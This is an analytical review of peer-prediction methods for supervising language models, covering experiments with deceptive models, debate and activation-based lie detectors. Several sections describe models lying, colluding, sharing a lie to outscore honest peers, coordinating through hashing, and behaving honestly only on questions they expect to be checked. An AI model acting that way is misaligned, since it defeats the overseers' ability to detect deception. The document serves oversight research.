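Qiu and colleagues explain inverse scaling by comparing the expert to a juror, the target to a defendant, and the source to an informant whose testimony helps the juror predict what the defendant will say. The less a juror can work out alone, the more they rely on the testimony, and the more a false statement harms their prediction.

The table illustrates this with made-up probabilities for an honest target's answer. The last column is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability after an honest source to the probability after a deceptive one.

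| Expert | Before reading the source | After an honest source | After a deceptive source | Advantage of honesty, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Weak | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.95 |
| Too weak to use the source | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The reward for honesty is about 17 times as large with the weak expert as with the strong one. But an expert that can't connect one answer with another gives honest and deceptive sources the same score. This account therefore requires an expert that knows little about the question but can still read answers well. Knowledge and reading ability usually improve together, so a medium-sized expert should work best, and the best size should increase as the answers become harder to follow.

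It also describes the final answer better than the reasoning. In the train example, one correct answer gained 20 bits from another, and only 1.68 of those came from the final answer. A strong expert may confidently predict the answer of 80 km/h but still be unable to predict the target's steps or wording. An honest source would then help a strong expert too, and a weak expert's advantage would be smaller than the table suggests.

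Qiu and colleagues add that the account fits their theory, in which a large gap resembles private information that one agent has and another lacks, but it fits only partly, because Theorem 1 also requires the expert to have the same prior as the participants and to reason perfectly from it. In their talk, they acknowledge that human overseers don't meet this condition, and a model with 135 million parameters is probably further from meeting it than one with 7 billion. In Lu and colleagues' theorem, errors in the expert's probabilities also reduce the lead guaranteed to honest reports. The case for small experts therefore depends on the experiments.

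### Honest and deceptive answers to the same question

In another test, which is easier to interpret, Qiu and colleagues ran two copies of a model, one honest and one deceptive, and counted how often the honest copy scored higher on a question. They tested six participant models and six experts, each with 360 million to 7 billion parameters. The table shows the results for four of the participants and the average for all six. Guessing would give 50%.

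| Expert | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 53% | 67% | 65% | 67% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77% | 74% | 75% | 81% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 70% | 44% | 54% | 62% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 79% | 77% | 75% | 73% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 74% | 80% | 76% | 74% | 73% |
| SmolLM 360M | 72% | 79% | 80% | 66% | 70% |

The rates range from 44% to 81%, with no steady trend as the expert gets larger. Qwen2.5 7B, one of the two largest, has the highest average, and Qwen2.5 3B has the lowest. The margins of error are at most one percentage point, too small for the sample of questions to explain these differences, which seem to depend on the particular models.

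Grouping the results by the gap somewhat supports the claim. The honest copy won 73% of the time on average when the participants were larger than the expert, and 65% when they were the same size or smaller. But the honest copies of larger participants also won more often whichever expert scored them. The average was 70% or 71% for every participant of at least 1.5 billion parameters, and 61% for SmolLM-360M, whose honest answers are probably often wrong. For the two 7B participants, SmolLM-360M and Qwen2.5 7B did equally well as experts, at about 75%, even though the gap was about 19 with SmolLM-360M and 1 with Qwen2.5 7B.

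These results are still encouraging, because a model with 360 million parameters recognised most of the lies of models about 20 times its size. But the wrong expert would do much worse. Qwen2.5 3B favoured the honest copy of Mistral 7B but the deceptive copy of Qwen2.5 7B. A developer would therefore have to test an expert on each model it will score, using some questions with known answers.

Each of these comparisons had only two participants, so the honest copy's lead must come from inconsistencies in the expert's probabilities or from the earlier answers in the prompts. This might contribute to inverse scaling, since a stronger expert with more consistent probabilities would give the two copies more similar scores, but it doesn't explain why Qwen2.5 7B did so well. The juror account doesn't directly apply either, because it is about an honest and a deceptive source with the same target.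 In a group of two, the honest copy and the liar each have to predict the other.

Combining experts slightly improved the detection of deception. Qiu and colleagues tried subsets of the six experts from the scaling test and compared each subset with its best single member, using R², a measure of how much of the variation in honesty the scores explain. With weights inversely proportional to model size, the average gain in R² grew as they added experts, but reached only about 0.04. With some other weightings, adding experts made the result worse. The best weighting favours small experts, which agrees with the scaling test, but this result comes from the same models, and Qiu and colleagues needed honesty labels to find that weighting.

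### Right and wrong answers

A model can be wrong without lying, so recognising instructed lies is not the same as recognising errors. Qiu and colleagues tested error recognition with four participants: Qwen2.5 at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct, for peer prediction, an LLM judge and a measure of consistency.

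| Size of the scoring model | Peer prediction | Consistency | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 360M | 0.10 | -0.02 | -0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | 0.08 | -0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | -0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 7B | -0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction worked best with a 0.5B expert, which did about as well as a 3B judge. The 3B and 7B experts produced negative correlations. The decline from 0.5B to 7B is consistent with inverse scaling, and the weaker results below 0.5B are consistent with those experts being too weak to use the source. But the 7B judge did better than any peer prediction expert, so a developer with a trusted 7B model would have done best to use it as a judge on these participants.

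The low correlations are only partly due to correctness having just two values, which is the explanation Qiu and colleagues give. If the scores follow a normal distribution and half of the answers are right, scores that perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones still have a correlation of 0.80 with correctness. Under similar assumptions, a correlation of 0.19 means that a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one about 61% of the time. The figure is 64% for the 7B judge and 41% for the 7B expert.

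The negative correlation may make the 7B expert look worse than it is, because the calculation mixes answers to different questions. By the juror account, a strong expert can already predict the answers to an easy question, so no source can gain much there. Right answers are concentrated on easy questions. In this made-up example, the right answers score higher on both questions but lower overall:

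| Question | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Three, each gaining 3 | One, gaining 1 |
| Hard | One, gaining 10 | Three, each gaining 8 |
| Average gain | 4.75 | 6.25 |

Comparing only answers to the same question would remove this effect. It would also be closer to how Qiu and colleagues use the score in training, where each pair consists of a better and a worse answer to the same question.

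### Mathematics and general knowledge

The correlation is much higher when Qiu and colleagues average over whole subjects. For Llama models of three sizes and 85 subject domains, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.50. It was 0.66 in science, technology and mathematics and 0.33 elsewhere, with large differences between individual subjects:

| Subject | Correlation between average score and accuracy |
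|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | -0.56 |

Each data point is one model's average result in one domain. Averaging removes most of the noise in individual answers, so a correlation of 0.80 for mathematics doesn't mean the score can grade a single solution reliably. A subject with three domains would have only nine points, so the correlations for narrow subjects are uncertain. The correlations also mix differences between models with differences between domains. The more relevant result for choosing a model is that, for every pair of models, a larger lead in score in a domain tended to come with a larger lead in accuracy.

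The scores were highest in subjects like intermediate algebra and number theory, and lowest in public relations, marketing and global facts, where reading another model's answer often made the expert's prediction worse. Qiu and colleagues suggest that peer prediction works better in the sciences because models' prior beliefs differ less there, which would make L0 in Theorem 2 smaller. The form of the answers may matter too. A correct solution to an equation limits what the steps of another correct solution can be, so reading one makes the other much easier for the expert to predict, whereas a correct date or name in a general knowledge answer is little help in predicting the rest of the text.

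This is a drawback for supervision, because developers need peer prediction least in mathematics, where a program can often check the final answer and, increasingly, the proof. Questions about history, law or politics are harder to check automatically, but the humanities result suggests that the score contains almost no information about accuracy on such questions.

### Ranking Llama models by size

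Qiu and colleagues also used Mistral 7B to score Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Larger models tended to score higher across all 37,079 questions. They used size as a stand-in for reasoning quality, which seems reasonable within one model family.

If the expert's probabilities were correct, the information shared by the 405B and 70B models would add the same amount to both of their scores. Their order would then depend only on whose answers revealed more about the 8B model's answers. A score that merely rewarded similarity might favour the 70B model, which is closer in size to the 8B model. The 405B model's lead therefore fits the idea that a better-informed participant shares more information with everyone, as in the example of the three reviewers. However, longer or more detailed answers could have the same effect, and none of the three models was trying to deceive the expert.

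### Different families and a model that learned to mislead

To check that the score doesn't just reward resemblance to an honest majority, Qiu and colleagues tested equal numbers of honest and deceptive versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which come from three model families. Smaller experts were again better at telling honest answers from deceptive ones.

The result makes simple resemblance to a majority an unlikely explanation. It doesn't rule out every shortcut, since all the liars had been instructed to deceive, and those instructions may have given their answers a common style. The three families were also about equal in size, so any participant's knowledge was probably available to some of its peers.

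Qiu and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to the deception that developers worry about. They compared MisleadLM, which learned to mislead people through ordinary RLHF, with Llama 2 7B, the model it started from, in a group that also contained other models. The smaller experts again did better.

This is the best evidence that the method can detect deception a model wasn't prompted to produce, but it comes from a single deceptive model with 7 billion parameters. RLHF may also have changed the length, layout or tone of MisleadLM's answers, which could have affected the expert. Comparing MisleadLM with a Llama 2 model given the same kind of training, but with accurate human feedback, would show whether the score detects the deception itself.

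### What only the stronger model knows

None of these tests covers a strong model that hides something its overseers can't find out. In the main experiment, the liars were copies of the honest participants, so the honest participants knew everything the liars were hiding, and the expert didn't need to know it. A developer supervising the most capable model may have no peer models that know what it is hiding.

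Suppose a strong model always knows the answer to a question with four equally likely options. If its peers are right 70% of the time and otherwise choose among the wrong options at random, its honest answer shares 0.64 bits of information with each peer's answer. If they are right 30% of the time, it shares only 0.009 bits. At 25% the peers are guessing, and an honest answer gets no reward. The reward for honesty therefore shrinks as the question gets harder for the peers. If the peers make the same mistake instead of guessing, a deceptive model could score higher by repeating it.

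An experiment could test this with existing questions. One strong model would join a group of much weaker ones and answer questions that it can solve but the expert and most of its peers cannot. In one run it would answer honestly, and in another it would give the false answer it expects its peers to believe. Researchers would then gradually replace the weak peers with stronger ones to find out how many informed peers are needed for the honest answers to score higher than the false ones.

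Newer participants would also make the test harder. All the models in Qiu and colleagues' experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and they typically gave answers of 300 to 1,000 words. Current models can write much longer arguments, and an expert as small as SmolLM-135M may not be able to fit several of them into its context window, let alone follow them.

### Debate and lie detectors

Two studies from 2026 take other approaches to supervising strong models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses newer models. A strong model proposes an answer and argues for it, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is correct. In the baseline, the judge hears only from the strong model. The outcome measure is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect answers.

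| Strong model | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | -0.2 points (not significant) |

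Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Of the three pairs with published parameter counts, debate failed in the two with the widest gaps. This is the opposite of inverse scaling, though three pairs are too few to establish a trend. Elasky and colleagues also cite earlier work by Engels and others, who tested four forms of oversight, including debate, and found that all four succeeded less often as the supervised model grew stronger.

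The study also shows why parameter count is a poor measure of capability. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the puzzles by itself and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5%. This was the widest gap in ability of the five pairs, and debate still helped. Peer prediction results would be easier to compare if the gap between models were measured by how many of the questions each can solve.

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, looked for lies in a model's internal activations instead of its answers. They trained a simple classifier on activations from examples labelled as truthful or deceptive. When the classifier flags a response, an expensive and reliable labeller grades it. A cheap labeller, who usually prefers a lie to the truth, grades the rest. The model then trains by reinforcement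 learning on a reward based on those grades.

With the classifier set to catch 99% of the lies in the training data, 34% of the trained model's responses were deceptive and escaped detection for Llama at 1 billion parameters, compared with 14% at 405 billion. The largest model had only one training run. Part of the improvement came from larger models being less deceptive before reinforcement learning began. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried rejecting every flagged response, which removes the need for the expensive labeller, and the resulting models were about as honest.

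In one respect this is stronger evidence than Qiu and colleagues have, because the models learned online from a reward they could have exploited by lying. But it doesn't involve a weak model supervising a strong one, because the classifier reads the strong model's own activations and so can improve as that model grows. The classifier also requires access to those activations and a set of labelled lies, and peer prediction needs neither for scoring.

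The classifier must be trained on labelled lies that resemble the ones it will be used to detect. When the threshold was set to catch 90% of lies, a classifier trained on the same kind of data flagged 0.3% of honest Llama responses and 1.9% of honest Qwen responses. In a summary of the study, Hollinsworth and colleagues report that classifiers trained on other datasets flagged 3.7% to 14% of honest responses for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. At the higher rates, the expensive labeller would have to check so many honest responses that the method would save little.

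Anyone who read the whole conversation could also see the lies in this study, since each prompt contained the facts that the model might hide. Hollinsworth and colleagues expect that a monitor reading the text would beat their classifier on this dataset, and they next want to test classifiers on lies where the text doesn't contain the relevant information.

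## What happens when most of the models lie, or share the same mistake?

A participant's score depends on what the rest of the group answers, so peer prediction can favour a lie once enough of the group tells the same one. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, a small expert handled such lies better than a larger one, though not in every case. Peer prediction can also fail when the group is honest, because models from different developers often make the same mistakes. Proposed remedies include more varied groups, human participants and occasional checks against the truth, but researchers have barely tested them on language models.

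### Adding liars to a group of four

Suppose that four reviewers judge each paper. As in the two-reviewer example, half of the papers are sound, and every reviewer is right 80% of the time. The expert uses fixed probabilities that would be correct if everyone were honest, which imply that any two reviewers agree on 68% of papers. The liars always report the opposite of their verdict.

As before, two honest reviewers average +0.096 bits from each other, two liars do as well, and an honest reviewer paired with a liar averages -0.296. The table gives each reviewer's average over its three peers:

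| Liars in the group | Honest reviewer, bits | Liar, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.096 | |
| 1 | -0.035 | -0.296 |
| 2 | -0.165 | -0.165 |
| 3 | -0.296 | -0.035 |
| 4 | | +0.096 |

Because this expert has no opinion about the papers, it favours whichever side is larger. A single liar also pushes the honest reviewers' scores below zero, so a negative score isn't a sign of dishonesty.

If all four reviewers write "sound" on every paper, each scores +0.444, as in the two-reviewer case, unless the expert adapts to the pooled reports and stops rewarding them. But an expert that adapts this way may fail to penalize a single liar. With one liar in the group, the three pairs of honest reviewers agree 68% of the time and the three pairs that include the liar agree 32% of the time, so the average is exactly 50%. If the expert based its predictions only on this average, no report would improve them,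 and all four reviewers, including the liar, would score zero.

### Lies that match and lies that don't

Most questions have more than one wrong answer, which helps the honest side. Take the four-option question used earlier to explain Theorem 1, where each participant picks the right option 70% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. The liars could all use the same rule, such as naming the next letter, or each could pick a random option that it thinks is wrong. With the expert's probabilities again fixed, the averages in bits are:

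| Liars in the group | Honest participant | Liar, same rule | Liar, random lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.036 | -0.372 | -0.372 |
| 2 | -0.168 | -0.168 | -0.304 |
| 3 | -0.372 | +0.036 | -0.236 |

Liars who share a rule score as well as honest participants once they make up half of the group, as the reviewers did. Random liars still score lower at half, because they match each other only 28% of the time, while honest participants match each other 52% of the time. With three random liars, however, the one honest participant scores lowest, because it matches each liar only 16% of the time.

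### What happened with language models

Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, with one, two or three of them instructed to deceive. When Mistral 7B was the expert, the honest copies scored higher than the deceptive ones if only one copy was deceptive, but lower if two or three were. When SmolLM-360M was the expert, the honest copies scored higher with one or two deceptive copies in the group, and the results were mixed with three.

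These results compare the raw scores that honest and deceptive copies received in the same run. Qiu and colleagues also made a counterfactual comparison, in which they kept the other participants' answers fixed and compared one participant's score for an honest answer with its score for a deceptive one. With SmolLM-360M, honest answers scored higher overall in this comparison for all three mixtures, including the one with three liars.

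The two comparisons can give different results. Suppose there are so many possible lies that no two liars tell the same one. In a group of three liars and one honest participant, no answers match, so all four tie on raw scores. But a liar who became honest would sometimes match the honest participant, so each liar has a reason to switch. The honest participant loses nothing by staying honest. Something similar may have happened with SmolLM-360M.

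The raw comparison matters for evaluation, because an evaluator sees only the answers the models gave, and the counterfactual comparison matters for training, at least while the other participants stay the same. Qiu and colleagues write that the small expert can still detect deception when most of the group is deceptive. Their results support the weaker claim that the participants would have scored higher on average by being honest.

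The difference between the two experts fits the claim that weaker experts are harder to deceive, but it could also be specific to Mistral 7B, which was a less reliable expert than Qwen2.5 7B in the test with one honest and one deceptive copy. Repeating the experiment with Qwen2.5 7B as the expert would help distinguish the two explanations. Qiu and colleagues also cite this experiment as evidence that the method works with two participants, but every group in it had four.

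### Does the score measure more than similarity?

The score would be of little use if it only measured how closely an answer resembled those of an honest majority. Qiu and colleagues answer this concern with a test that used equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from three families. They believe that either mixing the families or equalising the numbers is enough on its own to remove the effect of similarity.

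With equal numbers of honest and lying participants, neither group has a majority, but true answers still resemble each other more than false ones do. In the four-option example, two honest participants beat two random liars, even though the expert knows only how often honest answers agree. Mixing model families removes some of the similarity in style, but not the similarity between true answers.

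Relying on agreement isn't a defect for many questions, since peer prediction is designed to use the fact that the truth is easier to agree on. It becomes a problem when the false answers also match. Qiu and colleagues told their deceptive participants to be convincing but didn't tell them which lie to use, so their results don't show how an organised group of liars would score. A stricter test would give all the deceptive participants the same false answer to defend, then raise their share of the group from a quarter to three quarters.

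### Mistakes that models share

Models don't have to collude to give the same false answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong:

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose wrong options at random |
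|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Some of this agreement is natural, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But models from the same developer agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even those with different developers and architectures.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five levels of ability and compared each one only with models from other developers at its own level. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

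LLM judges have this problem too. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models without an answer key, and the judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84. Part of that correlation arose because better models also resemble good judges more, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy.

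The models in both studies are now old. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All the models were wrong on 5.2% of the MATH-500 problems. This figure rests on only 17 problems, and a fault in the answer key or the automatic grading would mark every model wrong at once. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, all the models failed on 12.7% when they had to answer without seeing the options, so no group chosen from them would have given a correct answer to those questions.

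Chen also measured how strongly errors were correlated among 15 of the models on a mixture of tests. The average correlation was 0.53 for models from the same provider and 0.46 for models from different providers. Choosing models from several providers therefore makes their errors only slightly less correlated.

Models can also share misconceptions about law, where a program usually can't check the answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

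### What a shared mistake does to the scores

The circle puzzle shows the effect on a single question. Suppose four participants answer it, and three honestly say 3 while the fourth correctly says 4. If the expert treats the puzzle like the four-option question above, each match adds 1.06 bits and each mismatch subtracts 0.64. The three wrong participants average +0.49. The fourth gets -0.64, but would have gotten +1.06 by also saying 3.

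An expert with perfect probabilities wouldn't make this mistake. Its probabilities would account for the puzzle misleading most people, so one participant's answer of 4 wouldn't make a peer's 3 less likely. In a written answer, the correct participant could also explain that most people say 3 because they forget the extra turn, which might help even a small expert predict the other participants' answers. Nobody has tested whether training on the score would teach models to write such explanations, and simply answering 3 looks easier to learn.

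A reward that is sometimes wrong in this way may still be good enough for training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* replaced some of the correct labels with the model's own most common wrong answer. Replacing up to 30% of the labels did little harm in most settings. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with 70% replaced, while Llama models did worse from 50% onwards. But those wrong labels were fixed in advance, whereas a mistake shared by participants that are all learning can become more common and then receive a higher reward.

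Some shared faults affect nearly every answer, which may make them more dangerous than mistakes on particular questions. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments on models with known faults, including sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Training a model on its own answers without any selection barely changed its sycophancy. All but one of the methods that selected answers for consistency made the model more sycophantic than this baseline did. Most of the methods had about the same effect as the baseline on reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward. None of the methods was peer prediction, but Qiu and colleagues' score also favours answers consistent with others.

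### A true answer that no peer could give

Qiu and colleagues concede that a participant gains nothing by reporting information that nobody else has. If the expert is imperfect, the participant can even lose by reporting it.

Suppose several models review a computer program and one of them notices a subtle security flaw. The expert gives a 1% chance that any particular peer will mention the flaw before reading that model's review, and a 30% chance afterwards. If the peer doesn't mention the flaw, the model that found it loses 0.50 bits, because its review made the expert consider the peer's silence less likely. If the peer does mention it, the model gains 4.91 bits.

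Reporting the flaw therefore raises a model's score only if more than about 9% of its peers mention it too. With 20 peers, at least two would have to mention it. An expert with correct probabilities would remove the penalty, but reporting a flaw that no peer ever found would still add nothing to the score.

The calculation somewhat supports using a large and varied group, since the log scoring rule gives a high score for a rare match and a small informed minority is enough. But the group has to contain that minority, and adding many participants that can't find the flaw makes matters worse, because each one lowers the share of peers that mention it.

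### Agreeing on something cheap

Participants can also earn high scores by agreeing on a feature that has nothing to do with quality. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016), Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown studied this problem in courses where students grade each other's essays. Grading an essay properly takes effort, but anyone can see at a glance its length, its formatting and whether it has many grammatical errors. Students could base their grades on these features and agree almost perfectly.

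Suppose the reviewers in the earlier example call a paper "sound" whenever it is longer than average. Their reports always agree, and half of them say "sound". Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which subtracts agreement across different papers, gives them a score of 1 - 0.50 = 0.50, compared with 0.18 for honest reviewers. The rule can't detect this strategy because the reports vary from paper to paper, as real judgements do.

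Gao and colleagues prove that no mechanism can rule this out if it uses only the participants' reports and has no prior information about how honest reports are distributed. Such a mechanism can't distinguish a pattern of agreement based on quality from one based on length. If honest judgements earn more than reports based on some feature that is easier to judge, there is another possible situation in which the two patterns of agreement are swapped and the easier reports earn more. When the patterns are the same, the rewards are equal, and participants do better by reporting the easier feature because it takes less effort.

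A language model serving as the expert doesn't quite fit this description, because it already has some information about what honest answers look like. It is also given the question, so it gives no credit for features it can predict from the question. As with the stock opening phrases, the danger is a feature that the participants can compute and the expert can't. Gao and colleagues point out that reviewers could turn an item's description into an essentially random grade by hashing it, which means running the text through a fixed calculation. Two strong models could choose their answers this way and then make up arguments for them. An expert with 135 million parameters could not do the calculation, so the first answer would seem to provide real information about the second.

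### Occasional checks against the truth

To remedy this, Gao and colleagues have someone trustworthy, such as a teaching assistant, grade a random sample of the items. The organiser pays each student for a sampled item according to how well her grade matches the trusted one, and pays her a fixed amount for every other item. Her pay no longer depends on the other students, so with enough checks, honest effort is her best strategy whatever they do.

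The number of checks needed depends on the payments. Suppose reading a paper costs a reviewer $30 of effort. On each checked paper, she earns $1,000 if her verdict matches the correct one and loses $1,000 if it matches the correct verdict on a different paper. An honest reviewer matches the first 80% of the time and the second 50% of the time, so she averages $300 per checked paper. A reviewer who judges by length averages $0. Checking 10% of the papers therefore earns the honest reviewer an average of $30 per paper read, just enough to cover her effort.

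To use the reports on the unchecked papers as well, the organiser could pay for them by peer prediction instead of a fixed fee. With Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule at the same scale, honest reviewers would earn $180 on each unchecked paper, while a group that goes by length would earn $500. The organiser would have to check about 56% of the papers before honesty paid the group better. Gao and colleagues, whose paper is subtitled "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse", prove that using checks alone never requires checking more papers than combining them with peer prediction, for all the mechanisms of this kind that they knew of.

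*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes that conclusion. It rates a peer prediction score by the share of tasks an organiser would have to check to motivate workers equally well. In its simulations, 50 workers labelled tasks with four possible answers, made errors at rates taken from a real crowdsourcing dataset, and were paid according to how their scores ranked. At a medium level of effort, several scores based on mutual information were slightly less effective than checking half of the tasks, while a simple count of agreements was more effective than checking 60%. The determinant rule that Peer Elicitation Games uses did poorly because its scores were too noisy.

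Gao and colleagues ask what it takes to make honesty more attractive than the best way of cheating together. Xu and colleagues assume that every worker reports honestly and chooses only how much effort to make. That assumption probably explains why simple agreement, one of the easiest rules to exploit, did so well in their simulations. Gao and colleagues' question seems more relevant to a group of models that might learn to coordinate.

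### Have these remedies been tried on language models?

Using diverse models has the most evidence behind it, but that evidence is indirect. Qiu and colleagues' mixed-family groups show that the score can work when participants come from three developers, but not that mixing families made it more reliable. Testing that would require a comparison with equally capable groups from one family, on questions where the models share a mistake. The figures on correlated errors suggest that the benefit would be small if developers chose participants by brand. It would make more sense to choose models that have been found to fail on different questions, although finding them requires some questions with known answers.

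Qiu and colleagues hope that adding human participants would make collusion harder and bring human preferences into the group. People may also add more variety than another model would. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites earlier research that found 0.1 to 0.3 to be typical for human forecasters.

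GRE-bench has used people as peers for language models, scoring machine reviews against human ones. But those models weren't trying to deceive anyone, and nobody has tested whether human participants would stop a group of models from colluding. People also share misconceptions, as the circle puzzle shows, and they can't confirm a discovery that is beyond them. If people gave only a small share of the answers, a model could still score higher by agreeing with the other models.

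Experiments with small numbers of labelled questions come closest to a test of spot checks. Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small labelled set to decide when to stop majority-vote training, before accuracy collapses. A hundred questions would be enough to detect a large drop in accuracy, such as from 51% to 34%, because the standard error is at most 5 percentage points. Stopping early would limit the damage but wouldn't change what the reward encourages.

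*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* goes further and uses labels as the reward. Training on only eight labelled mathematics problems raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B by 32 points before the reward levelled off. Llama 3.2 3B gained 11 points and quickly reached the highest reward by memorising the problems. The Llama models needed at least 512 examples to learn much that carried over to new questions. For some models, a few checked answers might help more than a large number of peer comparisons, as Gao and colleagues' theorem would suggest, though the experiment didn't combine labels with peer comparisons.

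Rewards tied to evidence can also reduce collusion directly. In *PROVE* (2026), training agents to base their verdicts on verified evidence cut collusion from 65% to 1% among models that review each other's work, but this was not a test of peer prediction.

Spot checks have a weakness that matters more with language models than with students. Gao and colleagues' guarantee requires that participants can't tell which items will be checked. A developer can check only questions that somebody can answer, and a strong model may recognise these because they are easier or resemble a public test. It could then be honest on those questions and follow the group on the rest. To test this, researchers could reward models with truth checks on easy questions and peer prediction on hard ones, while secretly holding the answers to the hard ones.
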